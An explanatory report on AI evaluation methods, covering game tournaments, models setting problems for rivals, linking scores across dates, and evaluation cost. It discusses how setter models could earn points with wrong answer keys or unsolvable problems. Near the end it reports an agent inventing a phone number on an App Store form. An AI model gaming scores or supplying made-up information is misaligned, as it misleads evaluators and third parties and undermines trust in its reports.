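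Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, ranks first in chess but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players complete squares. It used about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than any other model, so it may have lost games by hitting a limit rather than by playing badly. Plomecka and colleagues do not explain the result.

The same four models led whichever game the researchers left out, so the top of the table depends less on the choice of games than these cases suggest. The ratings are less informative further down. Results from the separate games are a better guide to which model plans or negotiates better.

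Ranking models by total chips won in poker also hides how they did against each opponent. Grok 4 came third in the ten-model tournament but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its total came from large wins against weak players, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90 percent of matches. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

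### A close contest between bad players

Ratings are only relative, so ten beginners and ten grandmasters could produce identical tables. In the chess tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was rated 122 points above DeepSeek V3.2, so it should win about two thirds of their games. That gap doesn't show that both models typically needed more than five extra attempts per game to find legal moves, and often more than ten.

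Game Arena uses Stockfish, a chess-playing program, to place models on an outside rating scale. Stockfish has adjustable skill levels, and a public list gives them approximate ratings based on long series of games against other chess programs. Game Arena plays models against several of these levels and estimates each model's rating from the results. If a model scores 75 percent against a level rated 1,400, the rating formula puts it at about 1,590. If it also scores 40 percent against a level rated 1,700, the formula puts it at about 1,630, so its rating is probably near 1,610. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that the estimate is less reliable for models whose strength falls outside the range of the levels used.

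The engine is also a fixed reference point, because the same version with the same settings will play as well next year as it does today. If all the models improve by the same amount, their ratings relative to one another will not change, but their results against the engine will. However, once a model always beats the engine's strongest level, evaluators need a better engine to measure further improvement.

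Chess is far from that point. When Game Arena opened, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* stated that specialised engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". An engine can also judge single positions, which shows where the models go wrong. The models play about equally well in the opening, which they have probably memorised in part, and the weaker ones fall behind in the middle of the game. Illegal moves are also concentrated later in the game.

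Few games other than chess have a standard opponent of known strength like Stockfish. Werewolf has none, so it is hard to tell whether the models' arguments would fool a good human player. The same problem affects MindGames, an arena at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say its four games depend on working out what other players know and intend.

### Competing through programs

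*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) has models write programs that compete against one another. Each model maintains a codebase over several rounds. In each round, the models first edit their code, then the programs compete in an arena whose rules reward, for example, the highest score, the most resources or survival. Nobody tells a model what to fix, so it has to decide whether to study the logs of the last competition, write tests, take notes or try a new strategy.

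Most coding evaluations specify a change and check it with prepared tests. CodeClash doesn't need to specify one, because it tests a model's program by having it compete against an opponent's. This makes it closer to work in which someone has to decide what to build, which METR's and Epoch's long coding tasks leave out.

Programs can play each other many times without further calls to the model, so luck within a competition is easy to reduce. More games don't reduce the luck involved in writing the programs. If a model happens on a good strategy in the first round, it keeps that advantage in every later round, and a thousand games between the resulting programs only show which program is better. Comparing models therefore requires many complete tournaments, each starting from the original code. As in chess, two closely matched programs may both be poor, and only an outside opponent, such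 as a program written by a skilled person, would reveal this.

### Models that write problems for rivals

*The Token Games* (2026) has language models duel with puzzles, a format similar to the contests in which mathematicians in Renaissance Italy challenged one another with lists of problems. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other 30 problems. Fior's were all cubic equations of one type, for which his teacher had left him a secret method. Tartaglia worked out the method himself and solved them all, while Fior solved hardly any of Tartaglia's more varied problems.

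Contests in which models set problems for one another have to exclude impossible problems, usually by requiring the setter to supply a solution that passes a check. This is easy when the task is to find a number with certain properties, because a short program can test both models' answers, which don't need to match. When the task is to calculate a quantity, the setter's answer usually becomes the answer key, so if it is wrong, correct answers from rivals are marked wrong.

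*MathDuels* (2026) had 19 models from nine companies write 30 problems each, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics. Of the 570 problems, 559 were valid. Each model then tried all the valid problems written by the other 18, which gave 10,062 attempts. A program called math-verify checks whether a solver's answer equals the reference answer, even if the two are written differently, such as 0.5 and 1/2. It does not check whether the reference answer is right.

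In *Auto-Arena* (2024), one language model writes the questions, and two candidates then debate over several rounds. A committee of other models discusses the debate and picks a winner. The debates raised the correlation between the resulting ranking and human preferences by 5 percent, which suggests that an opponent's challenges bring out differences that single answers don't show. Discussion within the committee raised the judges' agreement by 11 percent, but this is weaker evidence of quality because judges who persuade one another will agree more often whether or not they are right.

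### Scoring setters and solvers separately

Each model in a duel gets a solving score, based on how many of its rivals' problems it answers correctly, and a setting score, based on how often its rivals fail on its problems. *MathDuels* combines the two in a composite rating and compares the resulting leaderboard with one based on accuracy alone. It also tests several models at both high and low reasoning effort, which can show whether extra thinking helps one role more than the other.

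Ranking solvers by accuracy alone is slightly unfair, because no model has to answer its own problems. Suppose all 19 models are equally good solvers, and each solves 80 percent of every other model's problems, except those by one excellent setter, of which it solves only 40 percent. The excellent setter then scores 80 percent, because it never faces its own harder problems, while the other 18 models each score 77.8 percent. Fitting an ability to every solver and a difficulty to every problem, as in the first section, corrects for this. A model's setting score can then be the average difficulty of the problems it wrote.

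The setting score is much less precise than the solving score. A solver in *MathDuels* attempts about 530 problems, so a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. A setter is scored on only 30 problems. If the share of rivals who solve a problem varies from one problem to the next with a standard deviation of 30 points, the setter's average has a margin of error of about 11 points, no matter how many rivals attempt each problem. A small difference between two setters' scores is therefore weak evidence that one is more skilled.

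There is no strong reason to expect the models that solve problems best to also write the best ones. To write a hard but fair problem, a model has to know what its rivals find difficult and avoid mistakes without an answer key to reveal them. But a model that can't solve hard problems will have trouble checking them, so the two skills should be related if the validity rule reliably rejects flawed problems. The composite rating adds information only if the solving and setting scores rank the models differently, and it adds the most where those rankings differ most.

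### Hard for the wrong reasons

A model that earns points whenever rivals fail its problems has an incentive to write bad ones. The easiest kind to write has a wrong answer key. If three of a model's 30 answers are wrong and nobody notices, rivals will be marked wrong on 10 percent of its problems even when they solve them correctly, and the model will earn points for its own mistakes. Ambiguous questions also earn it undeserved points, because it can solve them under its own reading while rivals answer under another.

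Another kind of problem is valid but gives evaluators no useful information. A model can have a program multiply two secret 300-digit prime numbers and ask for the factors of the result. The model has the answer, and a computer can verify it instantly, but no known method would let a rival find it in a reasonable time. Less extreme versions are long calculations in which a single slip makes the answer wrong, or questions that depend on one obscure definition. Fior's cubic equations were of this kind until Tartaglia found the method for solving them.

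A better incentive is to reward problems that separate the rivals. With 18 rivals, a problem that nine of them solve distinguishes 81 pairs of models, and a problem that one solves distinguishes 17. A problem that nobody solves distinguishes none, so factoring the product of two primes earns nothing. The equilibrium method uses the same principle when it rewards its imaginary player for picking roles or prompts that produce larger gaps between models. Rewarding separation does not fully protect against wrong answer keys, because a key with a wrong answer that half of the models find tempting also separates them.

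Shared blind spots are harder to fix. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and if the setter, the checker and most solvers all make it, a model that answers correctly loses a point. Using judges from different companies helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Models also can't set problems about material that none of them has learned. Only an outside check, such as a formal proof or a person who knows the subject, can reveal these blind spots, and such checks bring back some of the work that duels were supposed to avoid.

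### Whether difficulty grows by itself

Almost every description of such tests includes the claim that they keep up with progress. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that the difficulty of games "scales with the level of competition". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that this prevents saturation. The subtitle of *MathDuels* describes it as a benchmark that grows.

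Results from Game Arena partly support the claim. GPT-5.5 led when the pool had 23 models. By November 2026 it was fifth of 39, behind four models that had joined later, so the competition at the top had become harder without anyone writing a new test.

However, opponents improve only if newer models play the game better, which does not always happen. In chess, OpenAI's o3, from 2025, is rated 238 points higher than Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and should win about 80 percent of their games. If new models stopped improving at chess, the chess tournament would stop getting harder, even if their other abilities improved.

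Some games also limit how far ratings can separate the best players. Mathematicians and programmers have proved that perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw, and that the player who moves first in Four in a Row can always win. Two perfect players would therefore tie a match at either game if they took equal turns moving first. A rating scale without a maximum would then show the best models tied, much as a saturated test does. Models are still some way from that point in Four in a Row, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next model by 87 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 62 percent against it. No one has proved how perfect play from the starting position in chess would end, and models are so far below chess engines that the game's limit hardly matters yet.

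When models set problems for one another, the ability of the other setters limits what a model's solving score can measure. Suppose every model writes problems that it can solve about half the time, so that their difficulty equals its own ability. On the logistic curve, a model 2 units better than its best rival will solve 88 percent of that rival's problems, and one 4 units better will solve 98 percent. The strongest model never has to answer the only problems that match its ability, because it wrote them. Its solving score can therefore get close to the maximum while its rivals are still failing on its problems. Its setting score can still rise, but only until no rival solves anything it writes.

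Evaluators could test whether the problems get harder by keeping an old model in the pool and recording how often it solves the problems of each new generation of setters. Its success rate would fall if the problems became harder, but also if they had wrong answer keys or relied on obscure calculations. Evaluators would therefore need an independent check of a sample of the new problems before treating a drop as progress. Games have a simpler safeguard, since the rules stay the same for each generation of players and an illegal move counts against the model that makes it.

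## Comparing scores obtained at different dates

An old model that stays in a pool of rivals also links this year's scores to last year's. Such links matter because most evaluations avoid a ceiling by changing what they measure models against. Some replace their questions, METR has added and replaced tasks, ForecastBench uses questions about new events, and a rating depends on which other models are in the pool. If the best score rises from 50 to 60 percent after such a change, the models may have improved or the new items may be easier, and the two scores alone don't show which.

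Every way of linking such scores holds something constant, and fails to the extent that the thing has changed.

### What evaluators hold constant

Organisers can keep some items, called anchors, unchanged from one version to the next and compare models on those. This assumes that the anchors stay as hard as they were for a model of a given ability. But they are the oldest items, so they have had the most time to leak. Suppose a new model would solve half of the anchors and half of the fresh items without memorisation, but has memorised enough answers to score 70 percent on the anchors. Organisers who rely on the anchors would then attribute the 20-point gap to harder fresh items and overestimate the model's ability.

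Evaluators can instead run old models on the new items. Nobody has seen the new items, so leakage is not a problem for them. The method assumes that each old model, its settings and its harness have not changed, and that the old and new items test the same ability.

A fixed opponent, such as the chess engine in Game Arena, or a fixed group of people can also serve as the reference. An engine stays the same, but using the scores of people who took the test once assumes that they still represent what people can do and that the questions they answered are comparable with today's.

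A statistical model can link results that overlap in places, even if no item, AI model or opponent appears throughout the record. It relies on invariance, which Stata, a maker of statistical software, defines as follows: if the statistical model fits the data exactly, its estimates of item difficulty should be the same whoever took the items, and its estimates of ability should be the same whichever items people took. Real results never fit exactly, so an AI model's estimated ability depends somewhat on which tests it was given.

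### A worked example

Suppose model X scores 60 percent on an old set and 45 percent on its replacement, and model Y, released later, scores 55 percent on the replacement. On the logistic curve, switching to an easier set multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. X's odds are 1.5 on the old set (60 to 40) and 0.82 on the new one, so the factor is 1.83. Y's odds on the new set are 1.22, and multiplying them by 1.83 gives 2.24, or about 69 percent on the old set.

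Adding X's 15-point drop to Y's score gives 70 percent, almost the same as the odds method. This shortcut fails near the top of the scale. If Y had scored 90 percent on the new set, adding 15 points would give 105 percent, while the odds method would give 94.

The estimate of 69 percent is less certain than a result from testing Y on the old set. If each set has 100 items and the errors are independent, the estimate's 95 percent interval is 53 to 82 percent, compared with 60 to 78 percent for the direct test. Using more linking models would narrow the estimate's interval.

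They would not remove errors in the assumptions. If X had seen some of the old items in training and would otherwise have scored 50 percent, the correct estimate for Y is 60 percent, and the estimate for every later model linked through X has the same error. The items in the new set might also vary more in difficulty, so that scores on it rise more slowly with ability. If they rise half as fast, Y's lead over X counts for twice as much on the old set, and Y would have scored 77 percent there. X's two scores aren't enough to detect this, because estimating a slope takes at least two models of different ability. If the old set tests programming and the new one tests mathematics, the calculation still produces a number, but it is meaningless.

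### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, links dozens of benchmarks through the models they have in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The dataset contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with three or fewer scores were left out. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

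An older table from Epoch AI shows how the tests overlap. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of a high-school contest.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | | |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
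| o3-mini (medium) | 138.6 | | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be compared through a chain of other models. GPT-4 is a weak link because it scores near the top of GSM8K and at the bottom of OTIS Mock AIME, and scores at either extreme are poor measures of ability. The full index includes other benchmarks that fill such gaps. The problem remains at the upper end, where Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet.

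A point on the index is one twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI set to 130, and GPT-5, which it set to 150. Over that distance, a point corresponded to four percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME and just over one on FrontierMath. According to Epoch, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula connecting the two measures, which accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with 138 minutes on METR's original suite.

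### Past values that move

Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's value can change without any new result for that model. The older table lists o1 at 140.8, while Epoch's later article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists it at 142.3. Frontier models gained about 13 points a year in Ho and colleagues' data, so this difference amounts to more than a month of progress.

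The index fixes the scores of the two calibration models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so any change in the estimated distance between them changes the other models' scores. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which puts o1 at 141.2 on the index. If new results lowered only GPT-5's estimate, to 2.60, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and o1 would rise to 141.9. A quoted ECI value therefore needs the date of its table, and values from different editions should not be subtracted from each other.

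*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, also estimates one capability number per model, but begins by fitting ten anchor benchmarks alone, which should make the scale less sensitive to later additions. The paper also pulls the least certain estimates towards the average of models first priced in the same month. This is a reasonable guard against noise, but it makes an exceptional model with few scores look more ordinary than it is.

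### Objections to a single index

The objection that Ho and colleagues take most seriously is that one number can't describe a model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness". So if Epoch adds mostly coding benchmarks over time, Claude models will tend to rise relative to the others without having changed.

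The weights are also arbitrary. The method works on average scores, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions or answers.

Epoch runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup and collects the other results from leaderboards and developers' reports, where the harness may differ and the developer may have picked flattering results. Epoch says that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this bias. It leaves out ratings like Arena's because the formula works only with scores between 0 and 1. The ECI has no maximum, but every test in it has one, so it will keep distinguishing the best models only while Epoch can find tests they don't saturate.

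An outside check suggests that conclusions about broad trends are fairly safe. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers trail the frontier. When it substituted Artificial Analysis's index, which covered 55 percent of the papers, two of its main results kept the same direction. Agreement in direction is a modest test, and the two indexes probably share some benchmarks.

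Finer conclusions, such as whether progress has sped up, are less certain. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier on their scale rose by 0.35 units a year before a break in spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

### How the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not changed them. Their published index on market questions was 80.3 in April 2026 and 75.6 in August. Dominus, who traced the cause, gives the formula as

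index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's. For the superforecasters, it is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. C, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, changes as more questions resolve.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
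| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for submitting the market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Between April and August the market did worse on the average question in the pool, so C rose by 37 percent, which lowered the index of any forecaster whose record had not changed. The superforecasters' lead over the market also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the square root compresses differences as C grows.

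The same drift hid most of the progress by AI. The best system's score on the published index rose by only 0.8 points. With April's value of C, the August leader, Cassi's system, would have scored about 81.5, a gain of 5.7 points. Everyone gets the same C on any one date, so the formula does not affect the order, and Cassi's place above the superforecasters in August is not an artefact of it. But comparing August's 76.6 with April's 80.3 would wrongly suggest that AI was still well behind.

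This explanation comes from one outside analyst, but other evidence is consistent with it. The formula matches the institute's published method, in which Kučinskas and colleagues apply the square root after averaging. Good Judgment recorded the 80.3 in April and converted it to a Brier score of about 0.039, which agrees with the formula. The institute's posts also show the superforecasters' overall score worsening from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026, with no new forecasts. Some of that change could come from questions that resolved in between.

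The August figures and the values of C come only from Dominus's calculations, which use the institute's public files. Two methods give nearly the same value of C, 0.0769 from averaging the published question difficulties and 0.0768 from working backwards from the superforecasters' index. The explanation is very probably right.

The institute could avoid the drift by fixing C at a stated value or by publishing the adjusted score beside the index. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes "an interpretable 0–100% scale", so readers will naturally assume that 75 means the same thing every month. The leaderboard's data file has a more basic problem, because on 4 March 2026 it switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better, without changing the column names.

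### Links that break

Once a developer withdraws a model from sale, nobody outside the company can test it on new items. Evaluators then have to link old and new scores through a chain of models whose periods of availability overlapped. In the example with 100-item sets, if each of four successive replacements had one linking model and scores near half, the interval around Y's 69 percent would widen to roughly 41 to 88 percent. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem if evaluators keep the software needed to run them, but the strongest models often cannot be downloaded.

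The same model name may also refer to different versions at different dates. Epoch's older table puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 125.7 and the June version at 122.2. Settings matter as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36 percent on OTIS Mock AIME in its ordinary mode and 78 percent when it could first reason for up to 32,000 tokens. The index values for the two modes differ by 4.4 points, or about four months of progress at the frontier.

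Scores obtained before and after a harness change also can't be compared directly. Applying the same correction to every model doesn't solve this, because models gain different amounts from a new harness, as Game Arena's retests showed. The only sound correction is to run the same models on the same items under both versions of the harness.

Human baselines also go out of date. Good Judgment raised problems with the 2024 forecasts, and the market that ForecastBench compares forecasters with may change. If AI systems trade on it and make its prices more accurate, a forecaster of constant skill will get a worse adjusted score.

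Renewing the human group does not give a fixed scale either. For Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals, Wilson lists bot team scores of −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, and −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that language models improved steadily over that period, so the bots probably did not become worse forecasters, and much of the drop must come from the professionals, the questions or luck. A renewed group is the better choice for finding out whether AI beats people now, but a poor one for measuring how much AI has improved.

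### What to publish

Dominus could trace the drift only because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes its code, its forecasts and a daily file of question difficulties. An evaluator who wants later readers to be able to link scores should publish:

- Every model's result on every item. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks publish nothing else. With item results, a later analyst can drop items that leaked or turned out to be faulty and recalculate the old scores.
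- The dated version of each model, its reasoning setting, the harness version and the budget.
- The scores of several models on both the old and the new version of the test. They should range from weak to strong, so that the analyst can estimate slopes as well as difficulties, and at least one should have downloadable weights. Evaluators need to make these runs before the older models disappear.
- The value of every constant in the score on that date, and the score without it.
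- Dated copies of the full table. *Frontier Lag* worked from a frozen copy of Epoch's data from April 2026, so other researchers can check its figures after Epoch refits the index.
- The models' complete answers. A later evaluator can regrade these with a corrected answer key or a different judge, even when nobody can run the model any more.

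## Weighing cost, precision and meaning against a fixed test set

Linking scores from different dates takes extra model runs and careful records, and an unchanged test set avoids most of that work. Anyone choosing an evaluation has to decide whether having no fixed maximum score is worth the added expense and the loss of precision and clarity. This table compares the kinds of evaluation from the earlier sections.

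| Kind | Main cost | Delay before a score exists | Comparability over time | What one unit means | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Writing and checking the items once | Hours to days | Good while the harness and budget stay the same | A percentage point is 1 percent of the list | The best models reach the top, or have seen the items |
| Renewed items | Rerunning models on every round | Hours to days after each round | Fair, with linking | A percentage point is 1 percent of one round | Rounds are small and differ in difficulty |
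| Task length | Timing skilled people on long tasks | One to two weeks or more per model | Good for the trend until the tasks change | An hour of work for a skilled outsider | Too few long tasks |
| Forecasts | New questions and a human comparison group | Weeks to years | Poor without a correction for difficulty | A squared error whose best possible value nobody knows | Systems repeat the market price |
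| Unsolved problems | Long model runs and reliable verifiers | Days, or months with referees | Good until solutions become public | One problem solved within the budget | Nearly every model scores zero |
| Outcome scores | Repeated long runs | Hours to weeks | Good in an unchanged simulator, poor in a live market | A dollar, or a multiple of a reference program's speed | One lucky run, a slow reference or a rule that agents can exploit |
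| Votes | Thousands of human judgements | Until at least 1,000 votes arrive | Poor, because voters and rivals change | A 100-point lead is 64 percent of votes | Voters reward style or miss errors |
| Games | Many matches with many model calls each | Until the tournament ends | Good against a fixed engine, otherwise poor | A 100-point lead is an expected score of 64 percent | One rating hides different results by game and opponent |

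Hours and dollars need more explanation than percentage points, though they sound more concrete. An hour in METR's measure is an hour of work for someone new to the code, and a dollar in Vending-Bench comes from a formula for customer demand. Anyone who has a fixed test set can see exactly what a percentage point on it refers to.

### The cost of running the best models

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running three fixed tests between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest prices on the market. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models cost more to run because they are larger and write much more reasoning before they answer.

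If testing today's best model costs $1,000, these rates imply that next year it will cost between $3,000 and $18,000 to test the best model, and $100 to $200 to test one that only matches today's best score. The rates come from just 19 months of data, and the rate for software engineering is very uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, the 90 percent interval for the yearly change in price runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50 percent.

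Agents cost more to evaluate because they take many steps on each task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 to run nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts at an average of $1.84 each. Costs vary widely. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running a leading model once through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 before providers' discounts for repeated text.

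Fixed test sets are not always cheaper than the alternatives. MathArena's 2025 contests cost about $40 per model, five runs of GPT-6 Astra on Vending-Bench cost about $4,000, and Game Arena's ten-game tournament cost about $36,000 per model. Most of this difference comes from the length and number of attempts, so a fixed set of long tasks can cost more than a renewed set of short questions.

Evaluating an agent on a fixed test set can take hundreds of runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, gives each agent five attempts at each of its 89 tasks, for a total of 445 runs. Evaluators can save by running fewer tasks, which *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studies on eight benchmarks. They can also stop a run once its outcome looks clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a program that predicts during a run whether the agent will succeed, and halts the run when confidence in the prediction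 is high enough. In tests on held-out agents, it used far fewer tokens and largely preserved success rates and rankings.

This saving is sensible for routine comparisons. It is riskier when testing whether a new model can do something no earlier model could, because a predictor trained on earlier agents may stop exactly the runs that would show it.

### A score means little without its budget

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The natural log of their odds of answering correctly rose by 1.30 a year, or by 0.68 with cost held constant. A year of progress would raise a score of 50 percent to 79 percent at the first rate and 66 percent at the second.

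The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified and on a practice version of the AIME contest. It also depends on which models the analysis includes. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, adjusting for cost did not change the trend. Seven models whose prices rose with their release dates are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

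The budget can also decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A solves 40 percent of tasks with $1 per attempt and 45 percent with $50, while model B solves 20 percent with $1 and 70 percent with $50. A ranks first under a $1 limit and B ranks first under a $50 limit. Both rankings are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them, without its limit, could choose the wrong model for their own budget.

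The type of limit also matters. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, limits the number of messages an agent may send. Raising the limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally, so an agent with twice the messages may cost well over twice as much. With a dollar limit, the amount of work an agent can do depends on its harness. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an experiment in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

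Spending more on a test run usually raises the score, but not always. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) cites an OpenAI analysis of two agent tests in which performance often rose linearly with the computing used during the test. But in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs, setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy more often than not. A developer who reports only the most expensive setting may therefore leave out both the best score and the best value for money.

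The solution is to report success at every budget up to a maximum. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security agents by recording the cost of each step. An attempt that solves a problem after spending $6 counts as a success at every limit of $6 or more and as a failure at lower limits. Running the evaluation once at the maximum budget therefore gives a curve of success against budget, along with the cost per solved problem.

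This works because the agents did not know their cost limit. An agent that knows it has $5 may work differently from one that knows it has $50, so cutting the record of a $50 run at $5 would not show what the agent could do with $5. Evaluators who tell agents their budget, as Epoch did on the Erdős problems, have to do a separate run for each budget.

### What fixed sets do better

When two models answer the same items, most of the random variation from the choice of items cancels out of the comparison. Suppose model A solves 120 of 200 items and model B solves 132, a lead of 6 percentage points. If each had answered a different random set of 200 items, the standard error of the gap would be 4.8 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

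Now suppose A and B answered the same 200 items. Their results differ on 24 items, of which B solved 18 and A solved 6. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. The standard error of the gap is 2.4 points, and matching that precision with different items for each model would take about 800 items per model.

Other evaluations only partly allow models to be compared on the same questions. In a renewed pool, models tested in the same round can be compared this way, but a new model can't be compared fairly with older ones once the round is in its training data. Each voter on Arena sees only two of the hundreds of models, and forecasters on ForecastBench often answer different questions.

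Fixed sets are also quick to rerun. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that evaluators can easily run an ordinary benchmark on an interesting model from an unfamiliar company as soon as it is released. He expects this to become harder as tests move to long projects and human graders. Repeating a question also costs little, so evaluators can measure how much a model's answers vary.

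If the items in a fixed test set are independent, a one-line formula gives the error bar on the score, whereas METR has to refit its curve many times to get one.

Outsiders can check a result on a fixed test set if they have the items, the harness and access to the model, whereas nobody can replay votes or live markets. Publishing the items, however, makes contamination more likely. Keeping them private protects against this, but everyone else then has to trust the organisation that holds them.

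### Whether saturated tests are still worth having

Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski are less worried about saturation than most critics. Burnham argues that a test is useful even if models score 100 percent on the day it comes out, because people then learn that AI can do tasks like these. Both also think that the value of testing may rise as fast as its cost, since knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. Burnham suggests measuring spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, which makes even a test that costs millions of dollars look small.

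Burnham's historical example is GPQA. Its makers built it in late 2023, before today's reasoning models, by paying experts to write questions and try each other's. He estimates that it took about two years to saturate, while some supposedly hard mathematics tests saturated as soon as the first reasoning model appeared.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends keeping saturated tests to catch regressions, where a new version fails at something the old one could do. If a model has scored 99 percent for a year and its successor scores 90, something has gone wrong. Saturated tests are also useful for comparing models on cost or reliability, since two models that both score 95 percent may differ tenfold in price.

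The first reason to doubt the more optimistic parts of this view is that benchmarks take time to build. Models could already do much of MirrorCode when it launched, although Adamczewski had expected it to be very hard. He and Burnham recommend publishing a small trial version early, and Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles his speed. Both shorten the wait before publication, but models still improve during it.

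The people who benefit from a test are often not the ones who pay for it. Even if the total benefits of testing rise as fast as its costs, a university group may stop testing because it can't afford to. Gundlach and colleagues say that high costs have already shifted much independent testing to private companies such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data.

Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that had appeared by the time models were scoring 50 percent. Burnham replies that people expect too much. A high score shows that a model can answer self-contained expert questions, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could do the rest of a scientist's work.

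Burnham's reading is the right one, but it weakens the case for expensive tests, because a narrower conclusion is worth less.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers respond to the gap between tests and reality by giving an agent one or a few long, real tasks and studying what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The tasks typically involve real users or services and days or weeks of human work. People may help the agent past obstacles that the test isn't meant to measure. The main result is an analysis of the agent's logs, which record its actions and reasoning, instead of an average score.

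Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. If a task is precise enough for a program to score, developers can also train on it, so scores can rise without a matching gain in real work. But an agent can fail a benchmark because a website requires users to prove they are human, or because nobody can afford a large budget for each of hundreds of tasks. For early warning, Kapoor and colleagues care most about what an agent can do in favourable conditions, since many people may soon be able to do the same cheaply.

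In the first example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The interesting part was the publishing process, in which the agent had to obtain certificates, write and host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a reviewer. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Development and submission cost $25, and checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied cost about $975 more.

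People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent forgot where it had stored its login details. The logs also recorded behavior that a pass-or-fail score would have missed. When Apple asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for a real one. Without being told to, it also found a cheaper way to check for replies, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

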